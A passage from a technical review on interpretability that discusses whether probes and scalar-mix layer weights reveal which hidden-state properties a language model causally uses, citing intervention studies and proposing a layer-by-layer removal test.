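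A probe can also fail to single out any layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe scored perfectly at each of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. Intervening on a single vision-language direction had its largest effect at layer 5, and a probe restricted to that direction also peaked there. The full probe did not show this peak because it used all 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. There would be little reason for a scalar mix trained on these hidden states to give any layer more weight than the others. In BAGEL, another model in the same study, probes located the information in particular layers, but intervening on a single direction had no effect.

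Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether networks use the properties that probes can read from them, on a task whose requirements are known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed one. Probes could read the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets. On the harder versions of the task, removing the direction for depth did not affect accuracy. Removing the directions for distance barely affected it, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it substantially.

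The networks needed a single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner. Blocking it lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1. Patching located this step in the second layer's attention. But the networks may still make some use of the properties that seemed unused, because changing the vectors that attention compares showed that the depth and distance directions help to choose the link. A finding that the model doesn't use a property therefore depends on where the researcher intervenes. Sharma and colleagues note that they tested only very small networks.

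Even within one hidden state, the part a probe relies on can differ from the part the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of learned directions. Changing some features changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while a smaller set of features consistently influenced both. Two layers could therefore have equal mixing weights even if the probe relies on features that the model uses in one layer and features that the model does not use in the other.

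### How to test a set of mixing weights

None of these intervention studies trained a scalar mix and checked its weights against the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues came closest, but they compared their results with the order of the pipeline and not with the weights. The direct test seems to be missing, although the tools for it exist. It would take three steps:

1. Train a scalar mix for one property on normalised hidden states, with several random seeds. Multiply each mixing weight by the standard deviation of the probe's readings from that layer.
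2. Remove the property from one layer at a time with a precise method such as LEACE, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the output changes beyond the change from removing random directions.
3. Compare the two profiles across layers, for several properties and networks, with examples of similar context length.

The weights would also have to predict the damage better than single-layer probe scores or layer number alone. Otherwise, a match might only mean that the weights and the damage both rise with depth.

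Removing a property from a layer's hidden state also removes it for every layer above, so the result counts all later uses together. A variant would isolate one layer at a time. If $P$ is the operation that removes the property and $\mathbf{u}^{(\ell+1)}$ is the update that layer $\ell+1$ computes from the hidden states it receives, the researcher would run

$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{u}^{(\ell+1)}\!\left(P\,\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

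Layer $\ell+1$ then runs without the property, but later layers still receive it. In the "boxes" example, only layer 2 would respond.

A linear probe reads a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ from the mix, which allows a test that takes less compute. Removing $\mathbf{v}$ from layer $\ell$ alone changes the probe's score by exactly $-\gamma s_\ell\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$. Removing it from the same layer during the model's forward pass shows whether the model's output also depends on it. If the output doesn't change, the model may still be using the property through another direction.

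Researchers could also train the probe to predict the effect of an intervention. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and patched each into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each hidden state by whether the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks. They probed only three late layers of each model, one at a time. A scalar mix trained on such labels from every layer would learn about effects on the output, but its weights would still describe only what the probe reads.
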